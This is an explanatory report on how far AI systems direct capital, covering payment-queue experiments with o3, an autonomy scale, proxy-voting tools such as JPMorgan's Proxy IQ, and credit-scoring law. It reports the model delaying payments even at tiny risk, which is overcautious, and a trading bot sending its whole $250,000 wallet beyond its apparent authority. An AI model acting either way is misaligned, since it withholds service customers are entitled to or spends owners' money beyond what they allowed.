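Large banks pay one another through systems that settle each payment immediately and in full. A bank can get the money from the central bank by pledging collateral, which is costly, or wait for other banks' payments to come in and reuse that money. Holding more cash reduces delays but is expensive. If many banks wait for each other, payments can stop across the whole system.

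Aldasoro and Desai told OpenAI's o3 model to pretend to be a cash manager and described three situations. No real money was involved. They ran each prompt ten times in a new session:

| Situation | Usual answer | Runs with that answer |
|---|---|---|
| $10 available, two $1 payments waiting, a possible urgent $10 payment in the next period | Delay both small payments | 10 of 10 |
| $10 available, payments of $1 and $2 waiting, a 90% chance of receiving $2, a 50% chance of an urgent $10 payment in the next period | Send only the $1 | 9 of 10 |
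| Three periods with costs for holding cash, delay and borrowing | Start with $5 | 8 of 10 |

The model's answers were consistent, but that doesn't mean they showed good judgement. In the first situation, the researchers lowered the chance of an urgent payment step by step from 50% to 0.1%. The model still delayed both small payments in all ten runs at 0.5%, and in seven of ten at 0.1%. The researchers interpreted this as a clear precautionary motive. If a bank followed this policy at 0.1%, about 999 of every 1,000 times it delayed its customers' payments, no urgent payment would arrive. The prompt gave no cost for delay, so the answer isn't strictly wrong, but few cash managers would want it as a rule.

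Aldasoro and Desai acknowledge that the usual answer in the second situation was not fully optimal. If the expected $2 arrives, the bank can send the waiting $2 payment and still have $10 for the urgent one. If it doesn't arrive, sending even $1 leaves only $9, which is too little. Sending $1 therefore carries the same 10% risk of falling short as sending $2, but settles less.

In the third situation, the model's usual answer was sensible but its explanation was weaker. A $5 payment was due in the first period, an urgent $10 payment was 90% likely in the second, and the bank had a 99% chance of receiving $5 in each. The explanation addressed the chance that both incoming payments would fail and described it as tiny. But one failure would be enough to leave the bank $5 short, and there is about a 1.8% chance that at least one fails and the urgent payment comes due. Starting with $5 is still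 better than starting with $10 unless emergency borrowing is extremely expensive, because the extra $5 costs 7.5 cents at the stated rate of 1.5%.

The researchers then had a newer ChatGPT agent fill in an online form with similar questions, which it did without help. When a question described suspicious instructions, such as several $50 million transfers from a client who normally sent between $1 million and $5 million, the agent tended to ask for a person to step in. In a working bank, this tendency would reduce the agent's control over the most consequential payments, as long as someone responded to its requests.

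In these experiments the AI system controlled nothing, because its answers moved no money. Aldasoro and Desai recommend keeping a person involved in high-stakes decisions, and place most of their tests at the second of five levels:

| Level | What the AI system does | Control right? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool | Sends alerts and answers questions about balances | No |
| 2. Assistant | Recommends transfers that a person carries out | No, if the person considers them |
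| 3. Operator | Carries out predefined steps without being prompted | No, if the steps leave nothing open |
| 4. Actor | Changes payment priorities within a person's risk limits | Yes |
| 5. Agent | Runs the whole process with little oversight | Yes |

Each level of the scale brings more independence, but not necessarily more discretion. A level 3 system may send thousands of payments that nobody reviews without making any choices about them. A level 2 assistant may in practice decide how much cash the bank holds if the cash manager never questions its advice.

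Even at level 5, counting every payment an agent handles would exaggerate the amount under AI direction. Suppose a bank uses $100 million of its own cash and credit to send $1 billion of customers' payments a day. An agent that manages the queue can choose when the payments leave, but the customers have already decided who receives the money. The agent's control right covers only the $100 million and the timing of the payments.

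In a paper covered by Payment Expert (2026), the International Monetary Fund expects agents to be able to choose routes for cross-border payments and manage treasury functions, but describes adoption as experimental. The Fund also warns that agents built on similar models could all act at once. If many banks used the same model and it tended to delay small payments, each bank could receive the money it relied on more slowly. The model's developer would then have far more influence over the payment system than any one bank's mandate suggested.

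### The tip that emptied a wallet

On 22 February 2026, an AI trading bot called Lobstar Wilde, which had been running for less than three days, tried to send a small cryptocurrency tip to a stranger on X. It instead sent everything it held, which by its own account was worth about $250,000. According to Finder, an OpenAI employee had built the bot days earlier, given it $50,000 and told it to "make no mistakes".

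The bot was technically able to send everything in its wallet, since the transfer went through. It was almost certainly authorized to give away much less. Nobody has suggested that its builder wanted a stranger to have the entire $250,000, and the bot sent that much by mistake.

Technical power is arguably still worth measuring, because it determines how much an owner can lose and an outsider can often establish it from an account's settings. The owner's intentions are harder to observe, and an owner who has just lost $250,000 has a motive to remember them as narrow. One could also argue that anyone who gives software unrestricted access to a wallet has accepted whatever it does there.

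Technical power would be a poor measure of who directs capital. It would include a bookkeeping tool that has far more access to a company's bank account than it needs. Adding it up across agents can also give more money than exists. Suppose a household connects three agents to a $300,000 account and tells each to manage a separate $100,000. If every agent can reach the whole account, their technical power adds up to $900,000, compared with $300,000 for their authority.

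A control right should be defined by what the agent is authorized to do, as in the working definition. Evidence of that authority should come from before any dispute, and includes the instructions, the signed mandate, the account settings and the earlier conduct of both sides. Conduct matters because limits can loosen without anyone rewriting them. If an owner sees an agent exceed a $50 limit every week and never objects, the agent's real authority has risen above $50.

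The amount under Lobstar Wilde's direction depends on what the bot was authorized to do. If its builder had allowed it to trade everything in the wallet, the full $250,000 was already under AI direction for trading, and the mistaken transfer did not increase that amount. The bot had no comparable authority to give the money away. A record should specify which actions an authority covers as well as how much money, because an entry of "$250,000" alone would not show this difference.

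Technical power should still be listed separately, next to the authorised amount, because the difference between them is the money protected only by the agent following its instructions. If a bank enforces the office agent's $50 daily cap, both figures are $50 a day. If the cap is only in the agent's instructions and the agent can log in to the account, it can send away $20,000 even though its authority is limited to $50 a day.

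## Voting shares on behalf of their owners

An AI system may direct how shares are voted even if it cannot buy or sell them, because the power to vote shares and the power to dispose of them can belong to different parties. People who invest through funds usually leave both powers to the fund manager.

### From the saver to the ballot

Suppose a nurse has $10,000 in an index fund, and one of the companies in the fund asks its shareholders to approve its chief executive's pay. The nurse will share in whatever the company gains or loses, but will probably never hear of the vote. It might reach the ballot like this:

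1. The fund's board hires a manager and agrees how much voting authority the manager will have.
2. The manager writes a voting policy, such as opposing any pay rise in a year when the company lost money.
3. The manager's staff or an outside firm studies the proposal and recommends a vote.
4. A voting platform enters that recommendation on the ballot as the default.
5. The manager's staff can change the default before the deadline. If they don't, the platform submits it.

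An AI system could take part at any of these points:

| Task | What an AI system could do | What it would then decide |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Draft the voting policy | Nothing, if the manager considers the draft |
| Research | Summarise the company's proposal | Which facts the staff see |
| Recommendation | Apply the policy to the proposal | Whatever the policy leaves open |
| Default | Fill in the ballot | The vote, unless someone changes it |
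| Review | Pick out the votes that a person should check | Which defaults nobody looks at |

A system that only recommends votes is an adviser, but it holds a control right over the votes if its recommendations take effect by default without anyone reading them and the voting policy leaves the system some discretion.

The policy's wording therefore affects how much the software must decide. A rule to oppose every director who missed a quarter of the board's meetings leaves it nothing to decide. The fund manager BlackRock's 2026 guidelines, as described in *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, 2026), are looser. BlackRock won't support large US companies whose boards are a "sustained outlier" in composition, but it doesn't specify what makes a board an outlier, so software applying the guideline would have to decide that itself.

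### Advisers that own no shares

Firms called proxy advisers already influence votes on shares that belong to other people. The two largest are Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), which has more than 3,000 clients, and Glass Lewis. According to Shu's *The proxy advisory industry*, ISS advised on 48% of the assets whose managers took such advice in 2021, and Glass Lewis on 42%. *Proxy Advisors* (2026) reports a concern that investment firms with few resources may leave their voting decisions almost entirely to these two advisers.

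Brian Daly, who directs the SEC's Division of Investment Management, partly blames regulators for the growth of the business of selling voting advice. *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting* (Daly 2026) traces the business to official statements that treated voting as part of a manager's duty to clients. Managers concluded that they had to vote on everything, and buying advice looked like the cheapest and safest way to do so.

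Proxy advisers are the closest human precedent for AI systems that direct votes, because they have no claim on the shares' dividends and lose nothing when the price falls. However, they earn fees, and critics complain that some also sell consulting services to the companies whose proposals they judge.

Critics often measure the advisers' power by how often managers follow their recommendations. *The Realities of Robo-Voting*, a report from the advocacy group ACCF, found that 175 asset managers with more than $5 trillion in assets followed ISS over 95% of the time. This measure can overstate ISS's influence, because most proposals are routine and ISS usually supports them. In one large sample of votes on executives' pay, ISS recommended approval 87% of the time, so a manager who approved everything without reading its advice would have agreed with it equally often.

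Counting only the cases where ISS opposes the company's board is more informative. *How Influential Are ISS & Glass Lewis Voting Recommendations?* (Morrison, 2025) reports these figures for several of the largest investors. Of these investors, Fidelity agreed with ISS most often on environmental and social proposals from shareholders, but it voted for only 44% of the ones that ISS supported against the board's wishes. Even this 44% includes proposals that Fidelity would have supported without any advice.

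### What a threshold at ISS revealed

The 87% figure comes from Malenko and Shen (2016), a study that tries to separate ISS's influence on shareholders from their agreement with it. *The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms* examined 2,020 "say-on-pay" proposals, which are non-binding shareholder votes on executives' pay. Average support was 93.2% when ISS recommended approval and 68.9% when it recommended rejection, a gap of about 24 percentage points. ISS had argued that such gaps don't prove influence, because it and many investors judge companies by similar principles. Shareholders may reject an outrageous pay package whether or not ISS tells them to.

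Malenko and Shen avoided this problem by using a rule that ISS applied in 2010 and 2011. ISS first looked at each company's total shareholder return, which combines price gains and reinvested dividends. If a company's one-year and three-year returns were both below the industry median, ISS examined its pay practices in depth. Other companies did not undergo this review and were more likely to get a favourable recommendation.

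A company just below the threshold has performed almost exactly as well as one just above it. The researchers also found no sudden difference in executive pay or other characteristics at that point. The recommendations did differ, so if shareholder support also dropped there, the recommendations were the likely cause.

Their graphs show the calculation in its simplest form. At the threshold, the chance of a negative recommendation rose by about 20 percentage points, and average support fell by about 5. Only a fifth of the companies received a different recommendation because of the threshold, so the whole fall in support must come from that fifth:

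influence of a negative recommendation = 5 ÷ 0.20 = 25 percentage points

A more formal estimate used the 403 proposals from companies within five points of the threshold. In that group, the chance of a negative recommendation rose from 10% to 25%, and the estimated effect on support was again about 25 points. With so few proposals, the estimate is probably rough. But in 2012, when ISS no longer used the rule, support showed no break at the same threshold, which suggests that shareholders weren't applying the threshold themselves.

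Measuring the effect of the advice requires a comparison with how investors would have voted if the advice had been different. The companies on the other side of the threshold provide that comparison, but a match rate does not. The estimated effect was close to the simple gap of 24 points, though nobody could have known this beforehand. Earlier estimates ranged from about 6 to 25 points.

The 25 points are the effect of a negative recommendation compared with a positive one, not with no recommendation. Strictly speaking, the figure applies only to pay votes in two years at companies near the threshold. Malenko and Shen think it may hold more widely, because the simple gap between the two recommendations was stable across other companies and later years.

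ISS had more influence at companies where institutional ownership was high but dispersed, or where more institutions held small positions or traded often. This fits Aghion and Tirole's model, in which people investigate less when they have less to gain.

Even so, ISS rarely changed the formal outcome. Shareholders rejected only 29 of the 256 pay packages that ISS opposed, and none of the 1,764 that it supported. But companies often respond to opposition even when the package passes. Malenko and Shen cite research finding that, among British companies where more than 20% of shareholders opposed the pay package, about 80% then removed the disputed practices. An adviser that moves a quarter of the votes can therefore change executive pay without winning a majority, and an AI system with similar influence could do the same.

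### Managers who follow advice automatically

Shu used a different method that covers more kinds of votes. US mutual funds have to report their votes to the SEC, and the format of the report often reveals which adviser prepared it. Shu used this to link funds to advisers and compare an adviser's clients with other investors voting on the same proposal. When ISS opposed a director, its clients were 20 percentage points more likely than non-clients to vote against that director. The difference for Glass Lewis was 13 points.

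The comparison controls for the proposal's merits, because everyone is voting on the same proposal, but it doesn't fully control for the clients' own views. An investor who dislikes long-serving directors may choose an adviser that also opposes them.

The software that managers vote with also seems to affect how they vote. Some investors buy advice from both ISS and Glass Lewis but vote through only one firm's platform. Those on ISS's platform agreed with ISS 13 percentage points more often, and those on Glass Lewis's platform agreed with Glass Lewis 19 percentage points more often. These investors could read both sets of advice, so convenience may explain part of the difference. A company that supplies an AI voting tool could gain influence in the same way, by pre-filling the ballot.

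Robo-voting is the extreme case, in which a manager follows an adviser on practically every vote. *The Realities of Robo-Voting* set the cutoff at a 95% match with the adviser's recommendations. *Should We Worry About Robo-Voting?* set it at 99% and counted votes instead of the managers' assets. It found that robo-voting was quite common among funds, but that the funds doing it tended to be small and together cast only about 2% of votes in recent years. A 99% match is hard to reach by independent judgement, though a manager could have studied ISS's policy and deliberately adopted it.

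Investors also influence advisers. Shu found that advisers were more likely to change a recommendation after many investors had disagreed with it. An AI system would respond to its users this way only if its developer or deployer arranged for it.

### Proxy IQ

In January 2026, JPMorgan's asset management business told clients that it would stop using proxy advisers for votes at US companies and use its own AI tool, Proxy IQ, to help decide how to vote. Banking Dive, a trade publication, reported that the tool would collect and analyse data from more than 3,000 annual company meetings and that the change would be complete by the end of March. Braswell adds that Proxy IQ manages the voting process and makes recommendations to the portfolio managers who choose a fund's investments.

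JPMorgan already had the authority to vote the shares, so Proxy IQ did not change who held it. According to Banking Dive, JPMorgan had planned to remove outside recommendations from its internal voting systems by the end of 2024 and to have the advisers leave them out of their research reports. If it did so, its portfolio managers had no outside recommendations during the 2025 season, and Proxy IQ reintroduced recommendations, now generated by software, rather than directly replacing those from ISS.

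Who directs the votes now depends on what the portfolio managers do with the recommendations:

| What happens to a recommendation | Who directs the vote | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| A portfolio manager considers it and decides | JPMorgan's staff | Recorded reasons, and changes on disputed votes |
| It goes through unread, and the guidelines left the matter open | Proxy IQ | Planted errors that nobody catches |
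| It goes through unread, but the guidelines settled the matter | The staff who wrote the guidelines | Anyone applying the guidelines would vote the same way |

JPMorgan seems to have enough people to review the recommendations. J.P. Morgan Asset Management says its stewardship team has more than 30 people, who work with portfolio managers and analysts. If each of the 3,000 meetings had ten items on the ballot and each item took five minutes, the review would take 2,500 hours, or about two weeks for each member of the team. Many meetings fall within a few months of spring, and the team has other work, but reviewing the recommendations is far more feasible than checking 400 trades a day.

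JPMorgan does not appear to have published how often its portfolio managers rejected Proxy IQ's recommendations in the 2026 voting season. Its funds' votes are public, but outsiders cannot tell from the votes alone whether anyone overrode the tool. Researchers could study ISS's influence because they had its recommendations as well as the votes, so the influence of JPMorgan's in-house advice is harder to measure.

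Market-wide voting totals do not isolate the effect of AI. Randall (2026), in *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low*, reports that average support for shareholder proposals rose to 27.9% in 2026, the highest in recent years. But shareholders submitted fewer proposals than the year before, and ISS changed its policy on climate and diversity proposals that season. Either change could have moved the average even if AI had no effect.

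On this evidence, the best description of Proxy IQ is an adviser of unknown influence, with JPMorgan's staff still in control. An override log could change that assessment, as could an experiment like the one with the bail judge, in which JPMorgan would withhold the recommendation from portfolio managers on randomly selected votes.

The opinion article *Jamie Dimon's bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow* (Torrenzano, 2026) warns that JPMorgan may be making itself a new gatekeeper in place of the old ones. But JPMorgan already decided how to vote its clients' shares, and Proxy IQ advises only JPMorgan, while ISS advises thousands of investors. The warning would be stronger if many managers came to use one tool. Wells Fargo's asset management business has also left the proxy advisers and will use AI technology from Broadridge, which supplies voting services to the industry, according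 to *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Preview* (Westcott, 2026). Glass Lewis plans to drop its standard voting policy in 2027 and offer clients several AI-powered research perspectives instead.

### The SEC on defaults and AI

Daly gave the speech on proxy voting in the same month as JPMorgan's announcement, speaking personally and not for the Commission. Daly observed that many managers use a proxy adviser's recommendations as default voting instructions, which managers can override, but only with effort. Daly also asked whether clients benefit from a manager's expertise if the manager's votes on non-routine matters nearly always match an adviser's standard policy.

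In the same speech, Daly recommended AI as a possible remedy. Daly imagined an agent that reads hundreds of companies' documents, compares them with a manager's stated values and produces recommendations at almost no cost. People would need to train such agents and review their output, and the tool should be one that "enhances—not replaces" human judgement. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026) reports that Daly applied this to models that can act on their own recommendations.

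Daly's two points are hard to reconcile in practice. AI can produce recommendations almost for free, but reviewing them still takes time. In the example of 3,000 meetings, the review takes 2,500 hours whether the recommendations come from ISS or from software. If a manager saves money by skipping the review, the AI system's recommendations become the kind of default that Daly criticised. They might suit the manager's clients better than a standard policy would, but the manager would no longer be making the judgement.

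Managers can reduce the work by reviewing only the votes that matter, such as mergers and contested elections of directors. The records should show who selected those votes. If the AI system did, it also decided which of its own recommendations managers would not review.

### Would funds that share a model form a group?

Suppose twelve fund managers each own 1% of a company and have never spoken to one another. They all use the same AI model to decide their votes, and all follow its recommendation to replace half of the board. Have they acted together?

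The answer matters because Section 13(d), the part of US securities law that requires investors to report holdings above 5%, adds up the shares of investors who act as a group. If the twelve counted as a group, they would have to report a combined 12% holding, even though none would have to report its own 1%. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the SEC to consider whether managers who use the same proxy adviser might form a group. Daly mentioned a concern that "habitual adherence" to an adviser's recommendations could create one, but only as an issue to consider.

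Asaro, Altman and Daniel (2026), lawyers at Akin Gump, call the idea a sharp departure from the SEC's earlier guidance, under which a group has to take some concerted action. In *SEC Investment Management Director Questions 'Vote-All' Proxy Practices*, they doubt that two investors can act in concert if neither knows how the other is voting, or even that the other exists. A group can face serious consequences beyond disclosure, including the loss of profits from certain trades.

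Morningstar found some evidence against coordination among managers in general. It compared support for shareholder proposals among the ten largest US managers and the next 40 over the three years to June 2025. The two groups voted so differently that Morningstar called the pattern "the opposite of coordinated activity". Smaller clusters of managers could still vote alike, and most of the period studied was before managers began replacing their advisers with AI.

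The case for treating the twelve as a group is based on the law's purpose. Congress wanted investors to know when someone could change who runs a company. A shared model can deliver 12% of the votes as reliably as a secret pact, and possibly more reliably, since members of a pact can change their minds.

But using the same model is not enough to make managers a group. The twelve managers may have voted alike because the board was plainly bad, and a rule that counted them as a group would also cover managers who had each read the same newspaper article. They couldn't comply with the rule either, because none of them knows what the others own. They would have a way to act together, even without a written agreement, if they chose the model because they knew the others would follow it, or if its supplier told them how its other clients were going to vote.

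If the managers no longer make any decisions, it is more accurate to say that one party directs the votes of all twelve. Rule 13d-3 already treats anyone who directs how others vote as having voting power, so a supplier that chose the model's votes might have to report the 12% itself, even if its customers don't count as a group. If no person at the supplier chose the votes, the records should list each manager's 1% once, as under AI direction, and name the model that all twelve share.

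Running the model on the same proposals with each of the twelve managers' voting policies would help to tell these cases apart. If managers with very different policies get identical recommendations, the recommendations come mainly from the model and the policies have little effect. The managers still have a good deal of control through their policies if the recommendations differ as the policies do.

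### Not voting, and copying other votes

In early December 2026, the SEC told managers that they don't have to vote at all. Its *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers* is aimed mainly at index funds and other strategies that follow a formula. If the manager fully explains the arrangement and the client consents, the manager can not vote, only abstain, or vote only on certain matters. If a contract gives the manager broad discretion and doesn't mention voting, the SEC assumes that it includes the authority to vote.

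The guidance also covers two ways for a manager to vote without expressing its own view (Almazora, 2026, *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients*). In mirror voting, the manager splits a fund's votes in the same proportions as the other shareholders' votes. In pass-through voting, the fund's investors state their preferences or choose from a menu of voting policies, and the fund divides its votes accordingly.

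These choices look neutral but can affect the result. Suppose an index fund owns 20 of a company's 100 shares, and the other shareholders cast 48 votes for a proposal and 32 against:

| What the fund does | For | Against | Abstain | Support, ignoring abstentions | Support, counting abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for | 68 | 32 | 0 | 68% | 68% |
| Doesn't vote | 48 | 32 | 0 | 60% | 60% |
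| Abstains | 48 | 32 | 20 | 60% | 48% |
| Mirrors the others | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 60% |

An abstention has the same effect as a vote against a proposal if the company includes abstentions in the total. Companies included them for 48% of the pay proposals that Malenko and Shen studied. Abstaining has an advantage over staying away because abstentions count towards a quorum, the minimum attendance that makes a meeting valid. The SEC cites an estimate that about 3% of meetings would fall short of a quorum if index funds didn't take part.

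A program that mirrors other votes has no discretion, so it holds no control right however many ballots it submits. But mirroring gives more weight to everyone who does choose how to vote. Suppose an index fund holds 20 of a company's 100 shares and an AI system directs 16 of the other 80. The AI system controls 16% of the vote if the fund votes independently, but 20% if the fund mirrors the other votes or doesn't vote. If index funds stopped voting while other managers used AI, the influence of AI systems could therefore rise even if they directed no more shares than before.

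SEC chairman Paul Atkins said on 3 December that managers who use proxy advisers remain responsible for their voting decisions and should rely less on any single source of advice, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes* (2026). A manager who replaced two proxy advisers with one AI model would not be following that recommendation.

### Savers who choose a policy

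Some voting power is moving back towards investors. Almazora reports that more than 900 funds offered pass-through voting in the year to June 2026, up from roughly 400 a year earlier. The fund company Vanguard runs the largest programme for individuals. It reports that participation rose from 82,000 investors in 2025 to 507,000 in 2026, and the assets involved from $9 billion to $151 billion (Vanguard, 2026).

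Part of this growth presumably came from opening the programme to more investors. Westcott reports that Vanguard added 17 funds for 2026, including its flagship S&P 500 fund, which brought the number of eligible investors to about 22 million. About 2.3% of them took part, and the $151 billion is just under 4% of the roughly $4 trillion in eligible assets. Vanguard plans to include all of its US equity index funds in 2027, and investors have already chosen policies for another $120 billion in those funds.

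Investors in the programme don't vote on each proposal. They choose one of five policies, and the fund applies it to their part of the shares:

| Policy | Share of selections in 2026, by assets | Whose judgement it follows |
|---|---|---|
| Company Board-Aligned | 38% | The company's board |
| Fund Proxy Policy | 28% | The fund |
| Egan-Jones Wealth-Focused | 22% | A proxy adviser |
| Glass Lewis ESG | 12% | A proxy adviser |
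| Mirror Voting | 1% | The other shareholders |

The manager presumably votes for the investors who chose the fund's own policy just as it would have anyway. The rest, with about $109 billion, moved their votes from the manager to someone else. More than a third of the money went to the board-aligned policy, which resembles the proxy forms of Means's time that let management's committee vote for absent shareholders. Exxon Mobil gives people who own its shares directly a similar option. Westcott says that by March 2026 over 100,000 of them, with more than 3% of the shares, had given standing instructions to vote with the board, though they can override any vote.

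Choosing a policy still gives investors real control, because they can compare the options and switch. The more than one million people in the retirement plans that have joined Vanguard's programme have less control, since their employers or other plan sponsors made the choice. Every policy also leaves some cases open, and these are decided by whoever interprets the policy, which could be an AI system.

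Investors could also let an AI agent choose their voting policy. If the nurse with $10,000 in an index fund had an agent pick a policy every year and never looked at its choices, the agent would hold a control right over the votes on that $10,000. Vanguard would still count the nurse as having chosen a policy.

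## Deciding who gets credit

A lender directs capital when it chooses who may borrow it. Suppose a bank lends a baker $50,000 at interest for five years to buy a new oven. The baker picks the oven, but the bank chose the baker to direct the money. If an AI system makes that choice, the system has allocated the capital, although the bank still receives the interest.

A loan is also harder to undo than most trades. A fund that regrets buying a listed share can usually sell it the next morning, but the bank usually can't demand its $50,000 back early if the baker keeps up the payments.

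Lending involves at least five separate choices, and different parties may make them:

| Step | What it settles | Who usually sets it when a lender uses a model |
|---|---|---|
| Score | The estimated chance that the applicant will repay | A model, built by the lender or an outside agency |
| Cut-off | The lowest score the lender accepts | The lender's risk managers |
| Approval | Whether this applicant gets a loan | A rule in clear cases, a loan officer in the others |
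| Price | The interest rate | A table of rates for each range of scores, or a second model |
| Limit | How much the applicant may borrow | A formula, or an officer within a fixed range |

The EU's highest court has ruled that producing a credit score can itself be a decision, although a score alone does not seem to determine who gets a loan. If a model puts the baker's chance of default at 4%, a bank that accepts up to 5% will lend and a bank that accepts up to 3% will refuse. The estimate is the same in both cases, and the outcomes differ because the banks' risk managers set different limits.

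### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a German company that estimates how likely people are to make their payments and sells the scores to lenders and other firms. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, known in court as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held and to erase entries OQ thought were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that it only informed its customers, who made the decisions.

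The data protection authority in the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA. OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). The CJEU ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* on 7 December 2023.

The case concerned Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The word "solely" had long been a concern, according to *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a note from the London barristers' chambers Cloisters. Read literally, it might let a bank avoid Article 22 by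 having an employee sign every refusal.

The court examined three conditions:

1. There must be a decision. The court read this word broadly enough to include calculating a score.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's calculation did.
3. The decision must affect the person significantly. The Wiesbaden court had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, so this condition was met too.

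The CJEU therefore held that an agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score that a lender "draws strongly" on when deciding whether to grant, continue or end a contract. It reasoned that a narrower reading would leave a gap in the law. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring under the rules on automated decisions, and the lender usually couldn't explain it because it didn't have the details. The court left the judges in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law validly authorised SCHUFA's scoring, but expressed serious doubts.

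The CJEU's ruling applies a legal test of real authority. The lender had the formal right to grant the loan, but the court looked at what happened when the score was too low. The title of Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) sums up the ruling.

The test has a weakness because a high refusal rate can also come from officers who study every file and would have refused most of the applicants anyway. A court would need to know how the officers work as well as how often they refuse.

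The judgment also does little to show who controls the lender's money. Like a platform that can block orders but not place them, SCHUFA could make a refusal very likely but could not make a bank lend. It also did not set the cut-off or the interest rate.

### What an applicant may ask

The same court returned to credit scoring on 27 February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of her credit standing, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The operator relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit information company, and the customer wanted to know how the company had reached its result.

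The CJEU (2025) held that the applicant was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. She had to be able to understand the decision and challenge it, so a complicated formula or a long description of every step would not be enough. A company might meet this standard by telling an applicant how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company considers some of the information a trade secret, it must give that information to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interest against the applicant's.

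An explanation of what would have changed a decision is also evidence about who controlled it. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that it would have approved the application if the applicant had missed two fewer payments. If the lender's written policy sets that threshold, people chose it. If nobody at the lender knew of the threshold until someone tested the model, the model determined something the policy had left open.

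### What counts as human involvement

The UK has since rewritten its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which means using personal data to assess or predict something about a person, as in credit scoring. The Act generally permits such decisions if the lender tells the applicant about them and lets the applicant comment, contest the result and get a person to intervene. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

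California's privacy regulations on automated decisions, adopted in 2025, are more specific. They apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Human involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The regulations cover lending, but California's privacy law exempts much of the personal information that banks handle under federal financial privacy law, so the test is more useful as a definition than as a guide to what American banks must do.

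The three tests would probably treat a refused applicant as follows:

| What the loan officer does | EU, after SCHUFA | UK | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs every refusal below the cut-off unread | Automated | Automated | Automated |
| Reads the file, but almost always follows the score | Probably automated | Unclear | Not automated |
| Weighs the score against income and collateral, and often departs from it | Not automated | Not automated | Not automated |

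The middle row is the difficult case. California's test concerns the reviewer's knowledge, work and authority, so an officer who always agrees after a proper analysis still counts. The European test gives more weight to how strongly the outcome depends on the score. For measuring control, California's questions are better at distinguishing a careful reviewer from one who agrees without checking. But the answers need to be compared with how reviewers behave, because an officer can have the authority to change a decision and also a daily quota that makes using it impractical.

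### Do loan officers improve on the model?

Loan officers can override a model by approving someone below the cut-off or refusing someone above it. Lenders track these overrides but rarely publish the rates. The Wiesbaden court found that low scores led to refusal in almost all cases, which implies that approvals below the cut-off were rare in German consumer lending.

Past loans give only half the evidence on whether overrides help. Suppose officers approve 50 applicants whom a model would have refused, and the model predicted that 15% would default. If four do, or 8%, the officers may have had information that the model lacked, although luck could also explain a difference this small. When officers refuse somebody the model would have accepted, nobody learns whether that person would have repaid. Researchers have therefore turned to experiments.

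*Machine plus man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020) reports an early field experiment with a credit-scoring company whose customers sell goods to other businesses on credit and review their credit decisions every month. The researchers gave a randomly chosen half of these lenders a slider on the company's platform that let them build their own judgement into the credit score. Lenders with the slider departed more from the credit lines that the model recommended. *Technology is changing lending* (Sutherland, 2021) summarises the results as larger declines in late payment and bigger sales orders.

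Random assignment makes it likely that the slider caused the improvement. It doesn't show that every adjustment was wise, and the slider may have helped partly by making lenders look at their customers more closely. These lenders also dealt with the same businesses repeatedly, so they had a good chance of learning things the model had missed.

Software did better than employees at underwriting car loans (assessing applications and setting their terms) in an experiment at a top-ten auto lender, according to *Rise of the Machines*. The algorithm's loans in the experiment earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate. The default figure is relative, so if 10% of the employees' loans had defaulted, about 9.3% of the algorithm's would have. Employees and software performed about equally on simple, low-risk loans. The employees did much worse on risky and complicated ones, and the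 gap was widest around thresholds where their interests were most likely to conflict with the lender's.

The two results are compatible because the car lender compared people with software, while Costello and colleagues compared software alone with software that people could adjust. People can be worse than a model at the whole job and still improve its results where they have information it lacks.

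Much of that information is "soft", meaning that it doesn't appear in accounts or credit files. Officers at a Chinese small-business lender studied by Liu gathered it partly by telephone. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) examines another small-business lender, where officers made the final decision after seeing an AI system's recommendation. The officers added more to profits when they used more soft information, and less when conflicts of interest or cognitive limits interfered. *AI-assisted Lending* (2026), a discussion of the study, lists the kinds of information in the officers' written comments, including business prospects, family support and explanations of a lawsuit. The 2025 study used the lender's records and did not assign discretion at random, so the cases in which officers used soft information may have differed in other ways.

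A lender can also change how much its officers question a model without changing their authority. In another field experiment, loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when the researchers encouraged them to evaluate AI recommendations critically, according to *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026), an interview with Tian Lu, one of the researchers. The officers could reject a recommendation with or without this encouragement. A lender that wants its officers to have real authority may need to invite them to disagree with the model. A record of who is allowed to override the model will not show whether the lender has done this.

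### Counting automated decisions in UK finance

In a 2024 survey, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, asked 118 firms about the separate tasks for which they used AI. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports that 55% of these tasks involved some automated decision-making and 2% were fully autonomous. The survey classed systems as semi-autonomous if they could make a range of decisions alone but were designed to involve people in critical or ambiguous ones.

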